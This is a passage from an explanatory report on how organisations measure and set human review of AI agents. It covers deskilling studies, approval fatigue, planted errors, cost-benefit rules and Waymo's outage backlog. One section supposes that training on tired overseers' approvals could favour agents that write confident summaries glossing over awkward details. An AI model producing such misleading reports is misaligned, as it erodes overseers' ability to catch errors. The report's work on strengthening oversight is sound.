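Automation therefore leaves the hardest cases to people who have had little recent practice. Better automation can make this worse, because rarer failures give people less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She also noted a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained through years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

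Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The argument fits some kinds of human review better than others. An engineer who must step in when an agent breaks a live service is much like Bainbridge's plant operator. A clerk who approves refunds still practises part of her skill whenever she reads a claim properly, and she can stop to think without a process going out of control. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The second step of the argument also needs newer evidence, since skill at judging medical images or code may not fade in the same way as skill at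 controlling a machine.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used the system on some days and not on others.

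Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, with a plausible range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

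On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent. A comparison of days with and without AI would therefore have shown a gain of about three points from the system, even though the doctors had found adenomas more often before they began using it. The drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent could be due to chance, but Budzyń and colleagues fairly warn that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit if exposure to it lowers doctors' unaided performance.

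The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because it compared periods before and after AI was introduced, without random assignment. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Doctors at another centre, which installed detection software in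 half of its examination rooms, showed no such loss between 2021 and 2023.

If AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably became less attentive rather than less skilled. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have become used to a marker on the screen and searched less actively without it. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused. The distinction matters to employers because a clerk who expects the software to find every problem needs a reason to look for herself, rather than the practice that would help if she had forgotten the returns policy.

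### Programmers who learned with AI

Bainbridge's concern about later generations is harder to test, because it involves people who never learned to do the work unaided. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a small experiment on this in which 52 programmers had to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

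The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. Shen and Tamkin report a 17 per cent gap, although 4.15 is closer to 15 per cent of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster either. More than half the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and the AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. This is likely because people working without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to solve them. Debugging is also the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code most needs.

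How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four participants who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39 per cent. Seven others, who asked it only about concepts and solved their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have contained better programmers. The result still gives employers a reason to try changing how trainees use AI before banning it.

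The experiment lasted about an hour, and none of the participants needed Trio for their job. The experiment measured how much people learned, so it provides no evidence that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. The participants also used a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents require even less thought from the user, which is plausible but still needs testing.

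*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other experiments, where AI often improves people's immediate work while their later ability to work without it stays flat or falls, depending on how they use it. The current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, according to the paper.

An employer can't easily tell from finished work whether this is happening to its own staff. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted solution after learning very different amounts. The qualifying rounds for supervised contests that forbid AI appear to reveal that difference. An employer could similarly have reviewers judge a few cases without seeing the agent's answer.

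### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. A user has to work on her own task while checking the agent's plans, tools and results, which arrive faster than she can read them. Most approval requests are routine, so she gets used to judging them quickly. She also has fewer chances to do the underlying work herself.

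They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer may approve anything that reads fluently, so training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and gloss over awkward details. Those summaries would then make careful review even less likely.

An organisation that uses graduated autonomy can have a similar problem even if it doesn't train any models. If its reviewers miss most errors, the agent's record will look good even if the agent performs badly.

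Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment, and its sources range from decades of research on automation to a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. The Polish doctors and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were using AI in their own work, not supervising agents. The testers in Anthropic's study had a task closer to supervising agents. They stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and those who had already seen many prompts did worse. But that decline happened within a session, and rest might reverse it. Anthropic also found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent more often than newcomers did, which is hard to reconcile with a steady loss of vigilance.

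There is good evidence that people often oversee agents badly. It is plausible that they get worse at it after months of overseeing, but testing this would require following the same reviewers over that period.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Their argument is convincing for live approvals but weaker when an engineer reviews finished code, because the code can wait until he has understood it.

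### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies and recommend combining several. Most come from earlier research, so the best evidence for them comes from people doing other kinds of work.

Researchers have tested deliberate pauses with ordinary AI advice, for example by making people record their own decision before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. People may like these systems less, however, so an employer can expect some complaints.

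The case for rotation rests partly on a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Mouloua, in which participants noticed more failures of an automated system after temporarily doing its task by hand. This result supports using brief returns to manual work to restore attention, but the experiment was too short to show whether they preserve skill over several years.

| Remedy | What the refund clerk would do | Evidence |
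|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pause | Record her own decision before seeing the agent's | Tested with AI advice |
| Rotation | Alternate between checking the agent and deciding claims herself | Tested in a flight simulator, over a short period |
| Practice without the tool | Decide some claims unaided every week | Bainbridge proposed a version in 1983; long-term benefit for agent reviewers untested |
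| Training in signs of fatigue | Learn to notice when she has started skimming | Proposed |
| Regular breaks | Stop before her attention fades | Research on vigilance supports it; the best interval for agent reviewers is unknown |

The trial in which doctors saw accuracy figures and colour ratings beside ChatGPT's advice adds some support for redesigning the screen. This evidence does not show how much any given remedy would help someone who approves an agent's actions all day.

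The remedies also take time. If the clerk had to record her own decision on every claim, she would do nearly all the work the agent was supposed to save. The shop could instead hide the agent's answer on one claim in twenty. Out of 400 claims a week, she would decide 20 unaided, which would take an hour at three minutes each. She would get regular practice, and the shop could see how often she and the agent disagree when neither has influenced the other.

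### What approval records reveal

Hsu and colleagues would use the time per decision and the share of proposals edited or rejected to judge a bank's approvals. Both are easy to record and can expose the worst cases, but changes over time are more informative than a single average. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated cases, whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. For example, a clerk who opens the customer's photographs for a £400 refund but not for a £10 one is probably using her time sensibly.

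All these figures can mislead. A long review time may mean that the clerk took a break, and a short one may reflect expertise. The rejection rate is also a poor measure of how many errors she catches. Suppose the agent gets two refunds in every 100 wrong. A reviewer who rejected two in every 100 at random would have the same rejection rate as a perfect reviewer but would catch only about one error in 50.

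Staff may also change their behaviour once they know what their manager measures. If the shop sets a minimum of 30 seconds per claim, a clerk can leave the claim open for 30 seconds, then approve it without reading it.

### How to plant errors

A planted error measures the catch rate more directly because the organisation already knows the right answer. The shop might add a refund for an item the customer never bought, or a refund to the wrong card. The clerk sees it in her normal queue, at an unpredictable time, in the same format as the agent's real proposals.

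The software must block the planted action whatever the reviewer decides. Hsu and colleagues call for this block in their proposed test. The organisation should check that it works before planting anything. The shop could block planted refunds by keeping them disconnected from the payment system.

If the shop plants 50 errors and the clerks catch 20, the catch rate is 40 per cent. Chance affects this figure, because another 50 errors might have produced 17 catches or 24. A common approximation for the 95 per cent range is:

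0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) = 0.40 ± 0.14

This gives a range of about 26 to 54 per cent. A more exact method gives 26 to 55 per cent. The range narrows slowly as the number of planted errors grows:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 26–55% |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 33–47% |
| 400 | 160 | 40% | 35–45% |

With 50 planted errors, the shop can be confident that its clerks miss a large share of mistakes of this kind, but it can't tell whether a rise in the catch rate from 40 to 45 per cent the following quarter is a real improvement.

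The shop can also use the catch rate to estimate the agent's true error rate. Suppose the clerks correctly reject eight of 1,000 real refunds, so the agent's error rate appears to be 0.8 per cent. If the clerks catch only 40 per cent of errors, the agent probably made about 20, and about 12 wrong refunds went out. Using the full range for the catch rate, the agent made between about 15 and 31 errors. The shop would be unwise to loosen human review based on the 0.8 per cent figure.

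### What can go wrong with planted errors

This correction works only if the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones. A refund for an item the customer never bought is easier to spot than one that misapplies an exception in the returns policy. The shop should base most of its planted errors on mistakes the agent has made, and report the catch rate separately for obvious and subtle ones. It should also count how many correct refunds the clerks reject.

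Planting too many errors at once can inflate the measured catch rate, because clerks who see errors more often may look harder than usual. If 1,000 weekly refunds contain 20 real errors and the shop adds 50 more, the clerks will see an error in one of every 15 cases instead of one in 50. Planting five a week for ten weeks would keep the error rate at about one in 40.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Some distrust may help a clerk who approves everything, but too much would lead her to redo all the agent's work. The shop can reduce this risk by telling clerks in advance that it plants errors and by pointing out each one soon after the clerk's decision. She then learns quickly what she missed and doesn't blame the agent for the planted error.

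Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. They suggest that missed errors should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Small samples are another reason not to punish individuals. If five clerks share the 50 planted errors equally and one catches two of her ten, the 95 per cent range for her catch rate is about 3 to 56 per cent. She may be no worse than her colleagues, so the shop should first look for causes that affect the whole team, such as the length of the queue or the design of the screen.

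## A procedure for setting the level, worked through for two organisations

An organisation can plant errors in the work its reviewers check and measure what share they catch. It can then work out which of an agent's actions are worth the reviewers' time. Most of the organisations in the earlier cases set their level of human review without that figure.

| Case | Cost of an error | Reversibility | Catch rate | Who set the level | Which way it moved |
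|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | From a spoiled file to a deleted database | High for edits, low for some commands | 13.6% for testers, 89% for the classifier | Anthropic, though customers can change it | Less human review |
| Amazon's shop | 6.3 million orders in the worst outage | High for the faulty change, none for the lost orders | Unknown | Amazon's management | More review |
| PocketOS | Two days without recent bookings | High, but only with Railway's help | Nobody reviewed the command | PocketOS and Railway | No added approval, but 48 hours to undo a deletion |
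| Doctronic in Utah | Injury to a patient | None once she has taken a dose | Unpublished | The state and the company | Less review planned, though doctors probably still approve every renewal |
| MASAI in Sweden | A missed cancer | Depends on how soon doctors find it | 80.5% of cancers with AI, 73.8% without | Researchers | 44% fewer readings |
| California health insurers | A patient goes without care | Partial, through an appeal | Unknown | The state legislature | More review of refusals |

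Only Claude Code and MASAI have figures for the catch rate, and human review went down in both cases. The figures aren't comparable, since MASAI's are the share of cancers found at screening. Amazon and California added reviewers without publishing any estimate of how many mistakes they would stop. They may still have been right, because the risk of a large enough loss can justify even a weak check.

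### When prior approval pays

A review costs money every time, but it prevents a loss only if the agent has made a mistake and the reviewer notices it. If *p* is the chance that an action is wrong and *d* is the catch rate, a review stops a wrong action with probability *p* × *d*. If stopping it saves an amount *L*, the average saving per review is *p* × *d* × *L*. Prior approval pays when that saving is greater than *c*, the cost of one review:

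*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

*L* covers only the loss that nobody can undo. If a later check can recover the rest, the organisation doesn't need prior approval for that part.

Suppose a furniture retailer's agent gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong, and the retailer never recovers a wrongly paid refund. A clerk who costs $30 an hour spends six minutes on each review, so *c* is $3.

| Refund | Catch rate | Average saving per review | Worth $3? |
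|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 80% | $0.32 | No |
| $2,000 | 80% | $16.00 | Yes |
| $2,000 | 13.6% | $2.72 | No |

The 13.6 per cent comes from a different task, approving coding commands in Anthropic's study, and refund clerks could do much better or worse. But it shows that a reviewer can be too careless to be worth paying, even when $2,000 is at stake.

The retailer can also rearrange the rule to find the smallest refund worth reviewing, which is *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*). This is $375 at a catch rate of 80 per cent and about $2,200 at 13.6 per cent.

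Changing the action can remove the need for approval. If the retailer issues a $2,000 refund as store credit and can usually cancel all but $300 of it after a mistake, *L* falls to $300. A review then saves $2.40 on average, less than it costs.

The basic rule leaves out the correct refunds that reviewers block. If the clerk wrongly refuses 2 per cent of correct refunds, and each refusal costs the retailer $50 in complaints and lost business, the average cost of a review rises by about $1. This raises the smallest refund worth reviewing from $375 to about $500.

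The catch rate depends partly on what the reviewer sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A catch rate can't be estimated from these reports, because people seldom report damage that a prompt prevented. But they support showing reviewers exactly what an action will affect, which might raise *d* without lengthening the review.

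For some tasks, people don't agree on which actions are wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A written returns policy settles most arguments about refunds, but an organisation whose reviewers often disagree should try the rule with several values of *p* and *d* to see whether the answer changes.

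### Tolerance as a ceiling

The rule compares the cost of a review with its benefit. It doesn't show whether the organisation can afford the remaining losses, which depends on its risk tolerance.

Suppose two furniture retailers use the same agent, and each pays 500 refunds a month, of $2,000 each. One is well funded and tolerates losses of up to $15,000 a month on these refunds. The other is in debt and tolerates only $3,000, because a larger loss could make it miss a loan repayment. If 1 per cent of refunds are wrong, each retailer would lose an average of $10,000 a month without review. Reviewing all 500 costs $1,500.

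| Catch rate | Average monthly loss | Loss plus cost of review | Within $15,000? | Within $3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| 13.6% | $8,640 | $10,140 | Yes | No |
| 40% | $6,000 | $7,500 | Yes | No |
| 70% | $3,000 | $4,500 | Yes | Just |
| 80% | $2,000 | $3,500 | Yes | Yes |

The well-funded retailer's losses stay within its tolerance whether or not it reviews. But the tolerance is only a ceiling on losses, so the retailer should still review if its clerks catch 80 per cent of errors, because it would save $6,500 a month after paying them.

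The indebted retailer needs a catch rate of at least 70 per cent. If its clerks can't reach that, it has to limit the loss in another way. It could cap the agent's immediate payment at $600 per refund and pay the rest once the warehouse has scanned the returned furniture. If the scan exposed every wrong refund, the average loss would be 500 × 1% × $600, or $3,000. The retailer could instead delay the whole payment until the scan, which would also bring the average loss down to $3,000 if the scan exposed seven in ten wrong refunds.

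These are averages, and some months will be worse. If errors occur independently, the well-funded retailer would exceed $15,000 in about 13 per cent of months without review. At a catch rate of 70 per cent, the indebted retailer would pay 1.5 wrong refunds a month on average. Its $3,000 limit allows only one, since two cost $4,000, so it would exceed the limit in about 44 per cent of months. To stay within it in 95 per cent of months, its clerks would have to catch about 93 per cent of errors. Before relying on the 70 per cent figure, the directors should decide whether $3,000 is a target for the monthly average or a limit they must not exceed.

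Small refunds need a limit too. If the indebted retailer also pays 10,000 refunds a month of $40 each, and 1 per cent are wrong, it loses another $4,000 a month. Reviewing them all would cost $30,000, so it would do better to correct the agent's most common mistakes.

### Where averages mislead

The rule works best for frequent errors of moderate size. It can give absurd advice about rare disasters.

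Suppose the retailer's agent also runs commands on the order database, and one command in ten million would cause a permanent loss of $5 million, enough to bankrupt the company. If reviewers would catch 80 per cent of such commands, reviewing a command saves 40 cents on average. A review costs $3, so under the rule nobody should review them. But without review, an agent that runs 2,000 commands a day would have about a 7 per cent chance of bankrupting the company each year, and few directors would accept that risk to save $3 a command.

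The retailer also can't know that the chance is one in ten million. After 10,000 commands without a disaster, the rule of three from the Utah case puts the highest plausible rate at about one in 3,300. At that rate, a review would save $1,200 on average. The average saving could therefore be anywhere from less than 40 cents to $1,200, so the calculation can't settle the matter.

Reviewing every command would cost about $2.2 million a year and still wouldn't prevent every disaster. As the PocketOS accident suggests, the retailer should instead keep backups the agent can't reach and remove the agent's permission to delete the database. It can then apply the rule to the smaller losses that remain.

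Averages also fail when the harm falls on outsiders. If the agent wrongly refuses a $2,000 refund, the customer loses $2,000 and the retailer keeps it. In the retailer's accounts, *L* is zero or negative unless the customer complains, so the rule would never recommend a review. The retailer should use the customer's loss as *L*, which makes reviewing a refusal worth $16, the same as reviewing a payment.

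That correction is harder to make for injuries, because people disagree about what dollar value to put on a serious bleed. Setting a separate limit on the number of serious errors avoids this problem, but Utah has not yet done so. In some cases the law already determines the level of review, as it does for refusals of care in California.

### Review capacity

The rule also assumes that reviews don't affect one another, which is unrealistic given approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes attention as a limited budget that every escalation draws on.

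Suppose a clerk reviews the retailer's 25 large refunds a day and catches 80 per cent of errors. Her manager adds 35 refunds of $40 each to her daily reviews, and her catch rate falls to 50 per cent. The extra reviews save $7 a day on average, but the retailer loses another $150 a day on large refunds because she misses more errors in them. The retailer is worse off even before it pays for her extra time.

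*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by Australia's industry department, recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set for each level of risk and period of time. It doesn't give a number, which is reasonable because reviewing a refund takes minutes and reviewing a change to a payment system may take an hour. The retailer can find its own number by planting errors on quiet and busy days and seeing at what load reviewers start to catch a smaller share of them.

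They also suggest that organisations track how long requests have been waiting for approval, the number of approvals per hour and the time reviewers spend on each case. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Software can save reviewers' time by choosing which cases people see. OpenAI reports that its coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often when a second AI agent reviews its riskier actions. OpenAI says this second agent still catches many of the actions people would want stopped, but that doesn't establish how many it misses.

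For the furniture retailers, suppose software flags 50 of the 500 large refunds, including four of the five wrong ones. Reviewing a flagged refund then saves $128 on average, compared with about $3.56 for an unflagged one. Reviewing only the flagged refunds takes five hours a month instead of 50. But clerks who catch 80 per cent of the errors they see would stop an average of only 3.2 of the five, leaving an average loss of $3,600 a month. That loss is acceptable to the well-funded retailer but too large for the indebted one.

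### When hundreds of cars asked for help

An organisation with enough reviewers for an average day can have far too few when every agent needs help at once. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but when the software is uncertain, a car may request confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes these assistants as advisers who answer questions and don't drive the cars. But a car that had requested confirmation at a dark intersection would wait for the answer, so a person in effect had to approve the crossing.

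Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some traffic lights failed at noon and that its cars coped well at first. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not every stop involved a dark traffic light, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

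The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if each crossing had taken a minute of an assistant's time, about 11 assistants could have handled them all if the crossings had been spread evenly over 11 hours. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars. But a backlog can still form when many requests arrive together. If 300 cars had asked for help in the same minute, 70 assistants taking a minute per answer would have needed more than four minutes to answer them all, even with no other city to serve.

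Waiting cars can also add to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and says they may be hard to clear if the company treats each car separately.

Much of the harm fell on people who had not chosen to ride in a Waymo. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on the hotline Waymo runs for first responders. Waymo blamed the wait on the same surge in requests. Since July, California law has required such hotlines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

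Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the event an "operational management failure" and not an apparent fault in the cars' software. The timing supports his view, because Waymo had five hours between when the first lights went dark and the surge, and then took almost another hour to suspend the service. The company later told city supervisors that it had wanted to take passengers to their destinations first.

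Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and it has since reduced this human review. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut. Cars there need not contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights, according to a Waymo director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). An internal alert also warns staff when requests rise suddenly.

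Fewer requests should prevent a similar backlog, but cars must then judge dark intersections correctly by themselves. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that they can, because Waymo doesn't say how many followed a person's confirmation. Waymo also declined to tell supervisors when it would have enough staff for faster responses.

The power cut also shows why a single default for unanswered requests won't suit every agent. Doing nothing is usually safe for a refund agent, because the customer just waits longer. But a car that stops in an intersection can block an ambulance, so it needs a different default, such as pulling over where it won't obstruct traffic.

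A storm tested Waymo's planning again on 18 November 2026. The company had reduced its fleet beforehand because of the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Reducing the fleet probably left fewer cars to get stuck, but it did not eliminate the problem.

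### The steps in order

An organisation can set its levels of human review as follows:

1. **List the agent's actions separately.** Mark those for which the law requires a person's decision.
2. **Block what the agent should never do.** Software should apply these bans before any other check, as in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), and from outside the agent, as Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose.
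3. **Make the remaining actions easier to undo.** Store credit, backups and delayed payments all reduce *L*.
4. **Estimate *p*, *L* and *c*, and measure *d* with planted errors.** If clerks catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could still be as low as 67 per cent. The indebted retailer would need about 100 planted errors, with 80 caught, to be confident of exceeding 70 per cent.
5. **Apply the rule to each type of action.** Count losses to customers and other outsiders as well as the organisation's own.
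6. **Compare the remaining loss with the tolerance.** Do this for an average month, a bad month and a mistake that the agent repeats until someone notices.
7. **Compare the busiest hour with review capacity.** Decide what the agent will do if nobody answers.
8. **Check that reviewers can act on what they find.** Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that overseers need to know the system's limits, see enough of what it does, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time.
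9. **Set triggers for changing the level, and name the person who must act on each one.** Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found that the proposed systems rarely connect monitoring signals to a person's responsibility to respond.

For refunds of $2,000, the two retailers could reach these decisions:

| Measured catch rate | Well-funded retailer | Indebted retailer |
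|---|---|---|
| 80% | A clerk approves each refund because it saves money | A clerk approves each refund because the losses would otherwise be too high |
| 40% | A clerk still approves each refund | A clerk approves each refund, and payment waits for the warehouse scan |
| 13.6% | Clerks check a sample while the retailer improves the review screen | The agent pays $600 at once and the rest after the scan |

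Both retailers would let the agent pay $40 refunds by itself and check a sample afterwards.

### Triggers for raising and lowering the level

The indebted retailer might start with a measured catch rate of 80 per cent and a clerk approving every large refund. It could then use these triggers:

| What happens | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| The catch rate falls below 70% | Cap immediate payments at $600 until it recovers |
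| Two wrong refunds go out in a month | Delay all large payments until the warehouse scan |
| A request waits more than a day | Add a clerk or pause less urgent reviews |
| The number of refunds doubles | Measure the catch rate and review capacity again |
| The supplier replaces the model | Keep or restore approval, and restart the count of correct refunds |
| Clerks find no errors in 2,000 large refunds | Replace approval with a monthly sample |
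| The sample contains a wrong refund | Restore approval the same day |

The figure of 2,000 refunds comes from the review rule. If clerks catch 80 per cent of errors, having them approve a $2,000 refund stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one in 530 is wrong. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 1,600 refunds without an error to show that its error rate is that low, if its clerks caught everything. Because they miss a fifth of errors, it needs 2,000, or four months' worth. At that error rate, it would lose an average of less than $1,900 a month without approval, which is also within its tolerance.

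Once approval ends, the monthly sample may be slow to reveal a problem. If the agent went back to getting 1 per cent of refunds wrong, clerks checking 50 a month would find an error in only about one month in three. The retailer should therefore also compare every payment with the warehouse scan and watch for a rise in complaints. After a single confirmed error from any of these sources, it should restore approval while someone investigates. If the error proves isolated, the extra reviews will have cost about $75 a day for a few days.
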